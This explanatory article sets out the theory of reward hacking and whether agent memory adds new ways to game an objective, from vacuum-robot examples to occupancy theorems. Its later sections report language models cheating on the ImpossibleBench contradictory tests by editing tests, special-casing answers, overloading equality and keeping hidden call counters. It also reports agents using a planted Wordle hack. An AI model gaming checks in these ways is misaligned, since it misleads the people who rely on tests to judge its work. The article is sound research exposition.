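# How an agent's memory changes the ways its objective can be gamed

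## Policies, memory and gamed objectives

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm adjusts an agent's behavior to raise a numerical score. A designer chooses the score, and it rarely captures everything the designer wants. When behavior earns a high score but fails the purpose behind it, researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming the objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the well-known case of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

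An agent has memory if earlier events can change what it does now, even when its present situation is the same. Memory might give an agent no new ways to game its objective, or it might allow exploits that a memoryless agent could not carry out. It might also just accompany the real causes of gaming, which would be long tasks and weak evaluation. Telling these possibilities apart requires some terms, most of them from the mathematics of sequential decisions.

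### A robot, a room and a score

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. For example, a robot vacuum might operate in a room that is either dirty or clean. When the room is dirty, the robot can vacuum it clean or wait. When the room is clean, the robot can wait or dump its dustbin on the floor, which makes the room dirty again. The room starts dirty, and the robot earns one point each time it vacuums up dirt.

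The state here is just "dirty" or "clean". *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) defines a state as all the relevant information, meaning that the state and the action determine the reward and the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of anything earlier. "Markov" refers to this property of the environment, and the agent may still use the past when choosing its actions.

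The history records that past as an alternating sequence of states and actions, such as dirty, vacuum, clean, wait, clean, ending with the present state. Puterman and Chan leave out past rewards because an agent that knows the reward function can work them out from the states and actions. In practice, agents often do not know the reward function, and in that case the history should include the rewards too.

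The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a robot that vacuums once and then waits forever has a return of 1. A robot that vacuums and then dumps the dirt, over and over without end, has a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.26. This second robot is gaming its objective, and it needs no memory to do so because it only has to see whether the room is dirty.

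### Policies, from the smallest class to the largest

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Policies fall into classes based on the information they use and whether they may randomize. Each class below contains the one before it.

- A deterministic Markov policy assigns one action to each state. The vacuum has four of these, since it has two options in each of two states.
- A randomized Markov policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, such as "when the room is clean, dump with probability one half".
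- A time-dependent policy may also use the number of steps so far: dump during the first ten steps, then stop.
- A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened. The vacuum could toss a coin the first time it finds the room clean, and from then on always dump or always wait, according to the toss.

The coin-tossing robot needs its history because the action it should take later, in the same clean room at the same hour, depends on what it did before.

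The terms for classes of policies vary between papers. Skalse and colleagues use "non-stationary" for policies that depend on the whole history, while *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses it for policies that depend only on the state and the time step. Many textbooks also let a "Markov" policy depend on the time step, and call it "stationary" only if it does not. Feinberg and Shwartz acknowledge in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* that there is "no standard terminology for policies". A theorem about non-stationary policies may therefore cover a much larger set of policies in one paper than in another.

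### Occupancy, and why returns are linear in it

The occupancy of a policy gives, for each pair of state and action, the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later occurrences discounted: ν(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a). It does not record the order of events.

For a reward that depends only on the current state and action, these counts determine the return. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* derive this in a few lines. Start from the return as a sum over time steps. Group the steps by the state and action that occur at them, so that each reward r(s, a) multiplies the discounted number of times its pair comes up. Take expectations, and that number becomes the occupancy:

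J(π) = Σ r(s, a) · ν(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

The expected return J(π) of a policy π is linear in its occupancy, so if one policy's occupancy is the average of two others', its return is the average of their returns. For example, the robot that tosses its coin once behaves like the robot that waits (return 1) in half its runs and like the robot that dumps (return 5.26) in the other half, so its expected return is 3.13. Tossing a fresh coin in every clean room is a different policy, with a different occupancy and a return of 3.79.

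Some authors, including Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) in *Correlated Proxies*, multiply everything by 1 − γ so that the occupancies add up to one. This doesn't affect the linearity.

### Proxy, true objective and hackability

The proxy objective, which is the one used to score the robots, gives points for vacuuming up dirt. Suppose the owner wants a clean room, so the true objective gives one point for each step that ends with the room clean. We can then use the occupancies to calculate each robot's return under both objectives.

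| State and action | Proxy reward | True reward | Occupancy, robot that waits | Occupancy, robot that dumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty, vacuum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.26 |
| Dirty, wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, wait | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Clean, dump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| Proxy return | | | 1 | 5.26 |
| True return | | | 10 | 5.26 |

The proxy ranks the dumping robot above the waiting robot, and the true objective reverses that order. Skalse and colleagues define hackability by such reversals. A proxy and a true objective are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies where one has a strictly higher proxy return and the other has a strictly higher true return. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

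Their example is a household robot that can clean any combination of three rooms: attic, bedroom and kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy and true reward are unhackable, because leaving out one room can make two combinations tie but can never reverse their ranking. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable. Cleaning just the attic then scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward.

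Rounding off the values of the rooms can cause a similar problem. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen have true values of 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen (2 against 1) but has a lower true value (2.5 against 3). Skalse and colleagues conclude, as a rough rule, that a proxy may omit details as long as all of them together matter less than any one detail it includes.

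Whether a proxy can be gamed depends heavily on the set of policies. In the earlier example, the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. If the robot can choose only between cleaning nothing, the attic, or the whole house, the proxy scores are 0, 1 and 1 and the true scores are 0, 1 and 3, so there is no reversal. Adding the option of cleaning the bedroom and kitchen creates one, because this option scores lower than the attic on the proxy but higher on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only two policies, the one that is optimal for the learned reward and a reference policy, and proves that its repaired reward is unhackable on that pair. This guarantee is much narrower than unhackability on the set of all policies.

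### What counts as memory in a real agent

A history-dependent policy, in the mathematical sense, can use the entire past to choose each action. Real agents keep only part of that past, and how much they keep and for how long matters most for how their objectives can be gamed.

The simplest form of memory is an internal register or recurrent state, a block of fixed size that the agent updates at every step. The coin-tossing vacuum's register only needs to hold "not yet tossed", "dump" or "wait". In recurrent neural networks the block is larger, and *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a compressed summary that can cover very long sequences. Compression loses detail, so different histories can look the same to the agent.

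A context window is the text a language model can take in at once. It holds recent events almost word for word, but its capacity is limited, so agents that exceed it often summarize older material. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) warns of "summarization drift," in which a rare instruction, such as never to call the production database directly, may survive one round of summarizing but be gone by the third.

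Some memory stores outlast the task. An agent writes notes, database entries or reusable code during one task and reads them in later ones. Du describes a loop in which the agent retrieves whatever is relevant to its current input, acts, and then updates the store with the action, the feedback and any reward. What it writes shapes its later decisions, and those decisions determine what it writes next, so one bad entry can do damage for many steps. These stores can also improve performance substantially. Du cites results on MemoryArena, a benchmark of interdependent tasks spread over several sessions, where task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when an agent that actively managed its memory was replaced with one that had only a long context.

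Surveys often sort these mechanisms differently. *Learning to Remember* (2026), for instance, sorts them by where the information is stored, so it groups the cache behind a context window with model weights. For studying gamed objectives, it is more useful to sort them by how long the information lasts. A persistent store can carry an exploit from one task into the next while the model's weights stay fixed, whereas a register or a context window normally empties when the task ends.

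Whether an agent is memoryless also depends on how the state is described. If an analyst counts the register's contents as part of the state, the coin-tossing vacuum becomes a Markov agent in a slightly larger world, even though its behavior is the same. Claims about what memory adds therefore need a fixed definition of the state and of how much of it the agent sees.

### Three readings of the question

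The question of whether memory gives an agent more ways to game its objective can be about behaviors, scores, or the exploits that agents actually find.

Memory by definition expands the set of possible behaviors. Over its first three steps, the vacuum has eight possible action sequences. Deterministic Markov policies can produce only three of them: "vacuum, wait, wait"; "vacuum, dump, vacuum"; and "wait, wait, wait". History-dependent policies can produce all eight. A deterministic Markov policy cannot produce "vacuum, wait, dump" because that sequence requires two different actions in the same clean room. A randomized Markov policy can produce it by chance, but not with certainty.

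Memory lets an agent behave in more ways, but it does not always make new scores attainable. If the proxy and the true objective are both sums of rewards for single states and actions, a policy affects the scores only through its occupancy, which measures how often it takes each action in each state. When the agent sees the whole state, every history-dependent policy has the same occupancy as some memoryless policy, and therefore the same scores. Memory can make new scores attainable when the score depends on the order of events or when part of the state is hidden.

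Experiments are needed to learn which exploits agents actually find, because an exploit can be available to every policy class and still go unnoticed until an agent has had several attempts and can remember them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports an experiment with the word game Wordle in which a way to get at the hidden solution was planted in the environment. Language-model agents played ten games in a row with memory kept between games, with 20 such runs per model. Three of the five models used the hack, often only after several games, and a model that had used it once almost always used it again. Memory did not create the hack, which was there from the first game. The high repeat rate also does not show on its own that remembering caused the repetition, since a model inclined to cheat would be more likely to cheat both the first time and the next.

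### What a larger set of policies implies

If two policies produce a reversal, every policy set that contains both of them contains the reversal too. A proxy that is hackable for memoryless agents is therefore also hackable for agents with memory. For the same reason, a proxy that is unhackable on the set of all history-dependent policies is unhackable on every subset of it. Adding memory can, however, make an unhackable proxy hackable.

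Optimizing the proxy does not necessarily give worse results as the set of available policies grows. In the three-room house, the true reward is 1 per room, while the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0.1 for each of the other rooms. If the robot can clean either the attic alone or the other two rooms, the proxy scores are 1 and 0.2 and the true scores are 1 and 2, so optimizing the proxy yields a true score of 1. If the robot can also clean the whole house, the proxy still ranks the first two options in the wrong order, but cleaning everything now has the highest proxy score, 1.2, and the true score rises to 3.

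A proxy is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of some pair of policies, even though optimization may never come near that pair. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" partly because some reversals involve a complicated behavior with a low proxy score and a high true one. Solving climate change could be such a behavior for an agent learning to wash dishes, but the agent won't learn it along the way. The path that training takes also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad output with a middling proxy score can stall training near it, even if that score is too low for training to settle on the output in the end.

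A reversal also doesn't indicate how bad the outcome is, so other researchers measure from a fixed reference point. Laidlaw and colleagues use a base policy. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy's ordinary behavior, and they call it reward hacking when optimizing the proxy lowers the true return below the base policy's. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, set the boundary between beneficial and detrimental at the value attained if nobody deploys an agent.

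The two standards can disagree about the same behavior. The dumping vacuum has a true return of 5.26. A careless robot that never dumps but vacuums a dirty room only half the time would have a true return of 9.09, so the dumping is reward hacking if that robot is the base policy. With no robot, the room would stay dirty and the return would be 0, so by Marklund and colleagues' standard the owner is still better off with the dumping vacuum.

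## The case that memory adds nothing when the agent sees the whole state

An agent with memory can follow policies that a memoryless agent cannot. However, Laroche and colleagues (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that for every history-dependent policy, there is a randomized memoryless (Markov) policy that takes each action in each state as often as the history-dependent one does, in expectation and with the usual discounting. The two policies therefore get the same score under every objective that adds up rewards for single states and actions, including both the proxy and the true objective.

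The theorem also covers agents that weren't deliberately given a memory. Laroche and colleagues point out that many practical systems are history-dependent, such as ensembles that combine several policies and policies that a learning algorithm keeps updating while they run.

### Building the matching policy

The matching policy comes from a simple ratio. Let ν(s, a) be the occupancy of the original policy, and let ν(s) be the sum of ν(s, a) over all actions, which is the expected discounted time the agent spends in state s. The Markov policy m then chooses action a in state s with probability

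m(a | s) = ν(s, a) / ν(s).

In states that the original policy never visits, m can do anything.

For example, suppose an agent has one state and two actions. "Loop" returns it to the same state, and "stop" ends the run. The agent loops twice and then stops, so it has to remember how many times it has looped. With a discount factor of 0.9, looping has an occupancy of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and stopping at the third step has an occupancy of 0.81. The Markov policy with the same occupancies therefore loops with probability 1.9 / 2.71, or about 0.70, at each step until it stops.

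A calculation confirms the match. An agent that loops with probability p is still running after t steps with probability pᵗ, so its discounted time in the state is 1 / (1 − 0.9p). For p = 0.70 this is 2.71, of which 1.9 is spent looping and 0.81 stopping. If the proxy gives one point per loop and the true objective gives one point for stopping, both agents score 1.9 on the proxy and 0.81 on the true objective.

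The two agents still behave differently. The memoryless one stops immediately in about 30% of runs and loops exactly twice in only about 15%. It loops more on average, 2.35 times instead of 2, but its extra loops come late, when discounting has greatly reduced their value. The matching probability depends on the discount factor.

### Why the counts agree

The proof for a finite Markov decision process rests on an equation for how an agent comes to be in a state. Either it started there, or it arrived from some state s by taking some action a. An arrival happens one step after the action that caused it, so it counts for γ times as much. If μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, then

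ν(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σ ν(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a), summed over all s and a.

This holds for any policy, with or without memory, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. By the definition of m, we can replace ν(s, a) with ν(s) · m(a | s):

ν(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σ ν(s) · m(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

The Markov policy m chooses its actions with these probabilities, so its own state occupancies satisfy this same equation. To see that the equation has only one solution, suppose there were two, and call their difference in each state d(s). Subtracting one equation from the other removes μ and implies that the total size of the differences, Σ |d(s)|, is at most γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, the total must be zero, so the two solutions are the same.

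The original policy and m therefore spend the same discounted time in every state. Multiplying that time by m(a | s) shows that they also have the same occupancy for every state-action pair.

### Roots in the 1960s

Derman and Strauch (1966) proved an early version of this result in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, for rules that depend only on the current state and the time step. Given any history-dependent rule, they construct a substitute that chooses each action in state j at step t with the same probability as the original, given only that the process is in state j at that step. If the two rules produce the same probabilities of states and actions at one step, they produce the same probabilities of states at the next, because transitions don't depend on the earlier history. The action probabilities at that next step then match by construction,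 and the same argument applies to every later step.

This version gives a match at every step, so it doesn't need discounting, but the substitute policy has to depend on the time step. With discounting, only the discounted total over all steps has to match, so the substitute no longer needs to depend on the time step.

In *A property of sequential control processes*, Strauch and Veinott (1966) showed that when an agent picks one of several rules by tossing a coin before it starts, a single rule can produce the same probabilities for the whole process, so the initial toss adds nothing.

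The version without a clock was also well known before 2022. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) lists proofs from 1996, 1997 and 2012 that extend to continuous states, such as positions and speeds. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes the ratio construction from a textbook by Puterman. The case that memory adds nothing therefore rests on a result that several researchers have proved independently, and its weak points are the conditions that result requires.

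### No new reversals and no higher proxy score

If two history-dependent policies produce a reversal, their Markov matches produce the same reversal, because each match gets the same scores as the original policy on both objectives. Memory therefore cannot make an unhackable pair of objectives hackable, as long as memoryless agents may randomize.

Memory doesn't raise the best attainable proxy score either. *The Fundamental Theorem* proves this from the occupancy result. Any policy's return from a given starting state equals that of its memoryless match, so it can't exceed the best memoryless return. The best memoryless policy doesn't have to randomize. In each state, it can pick an action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

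A machine with a single state and three buttons helps picture all attainable scores. The agent presses one button at each step. The true rewards for buttons A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 20 |
| Always B | 0 | 10 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 |

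If we plot the proxy return against the true return, these policies are the corners of a triangle. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) cites the general result that, in a finite problem with several objectives, the attainable combinations of scores are exactly the weighted averages of those that deterministic memoryless policies attain. A memoryless agent that randomizes can therefore reach every point of the triangle, and an agent with memory can't get outside it, so the lowest true return possible at a given proxy return is the same for both.

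### Which pairs of objectives are unhackable at all

Skalse and colleagues show that memory had little room to make hacking worse. On the set of all history-dependent policies, the only unhackable pairs of objectives are those in which the two are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order) or at least one is trivial (it gives every policy the same score).

The proof starts with an unhackable pair of objectives, neither of them trivial. Some policy must be best under both, because otherwise the best policy under the proxy and the best policy under the true objective would form a reversal. For the same reason, some policy is worst under both. Suppose an agent tosses a weighted coin before it starts, following the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum.

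Any policy π therefore has the same true return as the mixture at some λ = α, and the same proxy return as the mixture at some λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them has a higher return than π on one objective and a lower return on the other, which is a reversal. Since the pair is unhackable, α and β must be equal for every policy, so the two objectives rank all policies in the same order.

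On the three-button machine, "always A" is best under both objectives and "always C" is worst. The policy "always B" has a true return of 10, which matches the mixture at α = 0.5, and a proxy return of 0, which matches the mixture at β = 0. At λ = 0.25, halfway between α and β, the mixture has a true return of 5 and a proxy return of 2.5, so it is better than "always B" on the proxy and worse on the true objective.

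This argument assumes that the agent remembers its coin toss. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a hallway where an agent can move left or right. An agent that mixes the policies "always go left" and "always go right" picks one direction and sticks to it. If it mixes their action probabilities instead, it chooses a new direction at every step and wanders back and forth.

The occupancy theorem resolves the difficulty because it guarantees that some memoryless policy has the same occupancy as the agent that picks a direction and sticks to it. If the agent always starts at the same spot, this policy goes left or right with equal probability there and keeps moving away from it everywhere else. The agent doesn't need to remember which direction it picked, because its position already shows that.

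### Smaller sets of memoryless policies

Skalse and colleagues use a different argument that also covers much smaller sets of policies. Their Theorem 1 applies to any set of memoryless policies that contains an open set, meaning roughly that it includes some policy and every slight adjustment of that policy's action probabilities. If two nontrivial objectives are unhackable on such a set, they are equivalent on it.

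Their proof works with occupancies, in three steps:

1. Slight adjustments to the action probabilities can move the occupancy a little way in any direction that the environment permits.
2. Around a given occupancy, the neighbors with the same proxy return form a flat surface, and so do the neighbors with the same true return. If the two surfaces differ, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, which is a reversal.
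3. If the pair is unhackable, the surfaces must therefore coincide. Because both returns are linear in the occupancy, policies that tie on one objective then tie on the other throughout the set, and the two rankings agree.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives the same theorem from the slopes of the two returns. If their directions of steepest improvement differ at some point, a small step from there can produce a reversal, and if they agree everywhere, the objectives are equivalent. This proof doesn't require returns to be linear in occupancies, so it also covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

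Because the set of all randomized memoryless policies contains an open set, every pair of objectives that is neither equivalent nor trivial is already hackable for memoryless agents. Memory therefore adds no hackable pairs. The theorem also holds for policies that nearly always choose the same action in each state, and for policies whose return is close to the best possible, so considering only agents that do well on the proxy doesn't remove the reversals.

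Reversals close to the optimum can be small, though. On the three-button machine, pressing A 95% of the time and C otherwise gives a proxy return of 9.5 and a true return of 19. Pressing A 94% of the time and B otherwise gives 9.4 and 19.4. Choosing the policy with the higher proxy return therefore loses only 0.4 of true return. On this machine, a policy's true return falls short of the best by at most twice as much as its proxy return does. Theorem 1 gives no such limit, because it proves only that reversals exist.

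### Finite sets and a correction

Unhackable proxies are less restricted when the set of policies is finite, as with the deterministic Markov policies of a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues state in their Theorem 2 that if at least two policies in a finite set have different occupancies, every true objective has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

We can find an unhackable proxy by gradually changing the true reward function into its negative and stopping at the first tie between two policies that the true reward function ranks differently. Such a tie must occur because every strict preference between policies reverses along the way, and each passes through a tie before it reverses. At the first tie, no preference has reversed yet, so the reward function is unhackable. It is also not equivalent to the true reward function, because it ties two policies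 that the true one ranks differently. The path must avoid trivial reward functions, because otherwise all the policies could tie at once and make the proxy trivial.

In 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed that this is sometimes impossible. With two policies, a reward function can rank the first higher, rank the second higher or tie them, and a tie makes it trivial. The same problem arises with more policies if their occupancies all lie on one straight line, because a tie between any two is then a tie between all of them. The corrected theorem excludes this case.

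The mistake was in counting dimensions. The trivial reward functions form a set with at least two dimensions fewer than the whole space, so a path can go around it, unless the occupancies lie on a line. In that case the set has only one dimension fewer and blocks every path from one side to the other, like a wall across a room. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes the correction as minor, and it does not change Theorem 1.

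The three-button machine meets the corrected condition because the occupancies of its three deterministic memoryless policies form a triangle. Its proxy illustrates the theorem by tying B with C, which have different values under the true objective, without reversing any preference among the three policies.

### The exception for agents that cannot randomize

Memory does make a difference if the agent is deterministic. Without memory, such an agent can only press the same button forever, and the proxy is unhackable on these three policies. With one bit of memory, the agent can record whether it has already pressed a button, so it can press A once and C forever after, for a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 1. The policy "always B" has a true return of 10 and a proxy return of 0. The first policy scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true objective, so one bit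 of memory makes the proxy hackable.

An agent without memory could do the same by choosing at random. If it presses A with probability 0.1 and C otherwise, its occupancy is 1 for A and 9 for C, the same as for the agent that uses its bit of memory to press A once.

The reversal on the machine depends on mixing A with C. An agent that can only press A forever or randomize between B and C has infinitely many policies but no reversal, because all mixtures of B and C tie on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues give this as an example of an infinite policy set with an interesting unhackable pair.

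More memory also leaves less room for error in the proxy. Keep the proxy reward at 1 for A and 0 for C, and vary the reward for B, whose true value is exactly halfway between the other two. The pair is unhackable for these values:

| Agent | Proxy reward for B |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, no memory | 0 to 1 |
| Deterministic, one bit of memory | about 0.474 to 0.526 |
| Deterministic, unlimited memory | 0.5 only |
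| Randomized, with or without memory | 0.5 only |

With one bit, the agent can press one button forever, switch once from one button to another, or alternate between two buttons. Comparing the returns of these 15 behaviors gives the range in the table. For example, if B has a proxy reward of 0.6, "always B" has a proxy return of 6 and a true return of 10. Alternating between A and C, starting with A, has a proxy return of 5.26 and a true return of 10.53, so this proxy is hackable. A deterministic agent with any fixed number of bits still has only finitely many policies, so the corrected Theorem 2 still guarantees that an interesting unhackable proxy exists. As the number of bits grows, such a proxy has to match the true objective more closely.

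With unlimited memory, a deterministic agent can reach every point of the triangle. Suppose it has to divide its discounted time among A, B and C in given proportions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the present step makes up a tenth of the remaining discounted time. At each step, the agent presses the button with the largest outstanding share, subtracts a tenth from that share, and rescales the shares so that they add up to one again. The largest share is always at least a third, so no share ever becomes negative, and over the whole run the agent achieves the required proportions exactly.

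Noise in the environment can replace both memory and coin flips. Feinberg and Piunovskiy study "atomless" environments, in which no single state ever has a positive probability, as can happen when states include continuous random quantities. They prove that deterministic memoryless policies can then attain every combination of scores that any policy can. For example, if the machine displayed a new random number between 0 and 1 at each step, the agent could press A whenever the number was below 0.1 and press C otherwise.

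The exception therefore applies to agents with no source of randomness, either of their own or in what they observe. It does not apply to a language model that samples its outputs at random.

Even where memory creates a reversal, fully optimizing the proxy may be harmless. On the machine, "always A" still has both the highest proxy return and the highest true return, so an agent that fully optimizes the proxy does what the designer wants. The risk is in partial optimization, because an agent that starts with "always B" can raise its proxy return from 0 to 1 by switching to "A once, then C forever", which lowers its true return from 10 to 2.

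### Conditions of the theorem

The argument holds only if the agent sees the whole state. If part of it is hidden, the matching policy may have to act differently in situations that look the same to the agent. Both objectives must also be expected sums of rewards for single states and actions. An objective that scores whole histories can give different scores to an agent that always loops twice and one that loops at random, even if their occupancies agree. Finally, the agent's memory must be cleared between episodes (separate runs of the task), because notes from earlier runs would let it behave differently in each one.

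*The Fundamental Theorem* emphasizes that the matching policy also depends on where the agent starts. Suppose a robot can enter the same workshop from a test lab or from the street, and careful work earns one point under both objectives. The designer measures the proxy on runs that start in the lab but cares about runs that start in the street. Once inside, a memoryless robot can't tell which way it came, so it is equally careful in both cases and its two scores always agree. For example, a robot that is careful half the time, wherever it came from, scores 0.5 on both. A robot with memory can be careful only when it came from the lab, which raises its proxy score to 1 and lowers its true score to 0. Memory makes this reversal possible because the designer measures the two objectives from different starting points.

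The theorem also requires discounting, or some other guarantee that occupancies are finite. Suppose an agent can loop or stop at each step, and tosses a coin once to decide whether to stop immediately or loop forever. Its expected number of stops is one half. No memoryless policy can match this, because an agent with a fixed, nonzero chance of stopping at each step will certainly stop eventually, making its expected number of stops 1, while an agent with no chance of stopping has an expected number of 0. The ratio that defines the matching policy doesn't work here because the expected number of loops is infinite.

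This gap can make a pair of objectives hackable even though memoryless agents may randomize. Suppose an agent can loop for no reward or stop in one of two ways, X or Y. The proxy reward is 2 for X and 1 for Y, while the true reward is 11 for X and 10 for Y. A memoryless agent either loops forever and scores 0 on both objectives, or eventually stops. If it stops, choosing X with probability q and Y otherwise, it scores 1 + q on the proxy and 10 + q on the true objective. The two objectives therefore rank all memoryless policies in the same order.

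Suppose an agent chooses X with probability 0.6 on its first step and otherwise loops forever. It only has to remember that the first step is over. It scores 1.2 on the proxy and 6.6 on the true objective. An agent that immediately stops with Y scores lower on the proxy, at 1, but higher on the true objective, at 10, so the pair of objectives is hackable.

Even slight discounting removes the advantage of memory here. With a discount factor of 0.99, a memoryless agent can loop with probability about 0.985 at each step and otherwise choose X. The delay reduces its scores to the same 1.2 and 6.6, so the pair is hackable with or without memory.

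Objectives based on long-run averages can fail in a similar way. Derman and Strauch note that rules which depend only on the current state cannot always reproduce the long-run averages of rules with memory. Suppose an agent starts in a room with a one-way door to a second room. An agent with memory can toss a coin once and remember the result, so that it stays in the first room forever in half its runs and moves to the second in the other half. A memoryless agent with any chance of going through the door ends up in the second room in every run.

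Without discounting, the theorem still holds if the expected length of a run has an upper limit that applies to every policy, a condition that Feinberg and Piunovskiy call "absorbing". A task with a fixed maximum number of steps meets this condition, provided that the state includes the number of steps left, so a memoryless agent must be able to observe that number.

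## The case that memory opens new exploits when whole histories are scored

A memoryless policy can match the occupancy of an agent with memory, but it can't always match the sequence of events in each run. Suppose a run scores 1 if it contains exactly two loops and 0 otherwise. The agent that loops exactly twice and then stops always scores 1. A memoryless agent that loops with probability p at each step scores p²(1 − p) on average, which is at most 4/27, or about 0.15. This objective is non-Markov because the score depends on how the events of a run combine.

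Designers use such scores all the time. A software test suite is a common example, because a program usually passes only if it gets every test right.

### Contradictory tests

Suppose a task asks for a function that checks whether a number is prime. One test requires it to return True for 7 and another requires False for 7, so no correct function can pass both.

Suppose two tests call a function on the same input, and the first expects True while the second expects False. A function that always gives the same answer for the same input fails one of them. A function that returns True with probability p, independently at each call, passes both with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. A function that counts its calls can return True the first time and False the second, so it always passes both. With p = 1/2, the random function has the same occupancies as the counting function, because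 each returns one True and one False on average, but it passes both tests only 1/4 of the time.

More contradictions widen the gap. With ten contradictory pairs of tests, the random function passes less than once in a million attempts, while the counting function still passes every time.

Counting would help even if each test gave a separate point. The counting function would earn both points, while fixed and random functions would average one point. The answer that earns each point depends on how many calls came before, and a function whose only input is the number 7 doesn't have that count.

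*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a benchmark for language models made of tasks that nobody can solve honestly. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects. A language model altered the tests in two ways. A "one-off" change gives one test a wrong expected value. A "conflicting" change adds a copy of a test with a different expected value, so that the two tests contradict each other. The benchmark includes 103 LiveCodeBench tasks and 349 SWE-bench tasks, each in both versions. For SWE-bench, it excludes any altered tests that either the project's real repair or the unrepaired code could pass.

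The instructions tell the model to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. Zhong and colleagues therefore count every pass as cheating. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the cheating rate was 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3.

### Stored state in the programs that models wrote

Zhong and colleagues found four kinds of cheat:

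- Editing the tests.
- Special-casing, where the program recognizes a test and returns the answer it requires.
- Overloading comparison operators, where the program changes what "equal" means for its own outputs.
- Recording extra state, where the program stores information between calls so that the same input can give different results.

A test of database software required two different outputs for the same settings. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a program for it that keeps a stored count of calls using those settings. On the second such call, the program returns the contradictory database name, and otherwise it behaves normally.

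OpenAI's o3 solved a similar problem without counting. One test required two objects to be unequal at first and equal later, with a "less than" comparison in between. o3's program sets a hidden flag whenever it makes a "less than" comparison, and the flag changes the result of later equality checks.

The memory in these examples is in the program, not in the model that wrote it. A model can write a call counter without remembering any earlier task or attempt, because the contradictory tests are in its current input. The examples show that a program with memory can pass tests that an ordinary program without memory cannot, but not that a coding agent cheats more when it has more memory.

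Cheats that used no memory also worked. When a test required one error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 returned an object that counts as equal to any string. The limit of 1/4 for memoryless functions therefore applies only if they return ordinary values and leave the tests intact.

Claude Opus 4 classified the successful cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks into four kinds, and model families differed in which kinds they used. For GPT-5 and o3, each kind made up more than 14% of cheats. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly used one kind, editing the tests, which made up more than 79% of their cheats.

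These shares are approximate because the categories overlap. Claude Sonnet 3.7's call counter also includes a special case for a particular test. The paper presents one of GPT-4.1's cheats as hardcoding, but it also carries information from one call to the next, because it replaces an object's class when a test accesses a certain attribute.

Contradictory tests don't always lead models to such tricks. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench version. None passed a conflicting task, and all their cheats were special cases for one-off tests.

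### Covering every room in a single run

Exploration is another task where the whole run matters. An agent that explores a building should spread its visits evenly. Researchers often measure how evenly it does so with entropy, H = −Σ d(s) log d(s), where d(s) is the share of time spent in state s. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal.

Earlier work averaged how often the agent visits each state over infinitely many runs, then calculated the entropy of that average. Memoryless policies are sufficient for this objective because it depends only on the average visit frequencies. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) instead calculates the entropy within each run, then averages the results.

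An example that illustrates the difference is an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. A memoryless agent picks a room at random, comes back and picks at random again, so it explores the same room twice in half its runs. An agent that remembers the first room always goes to the other one next. Averaged over many runs, both agents divide their time equally between the rooms.

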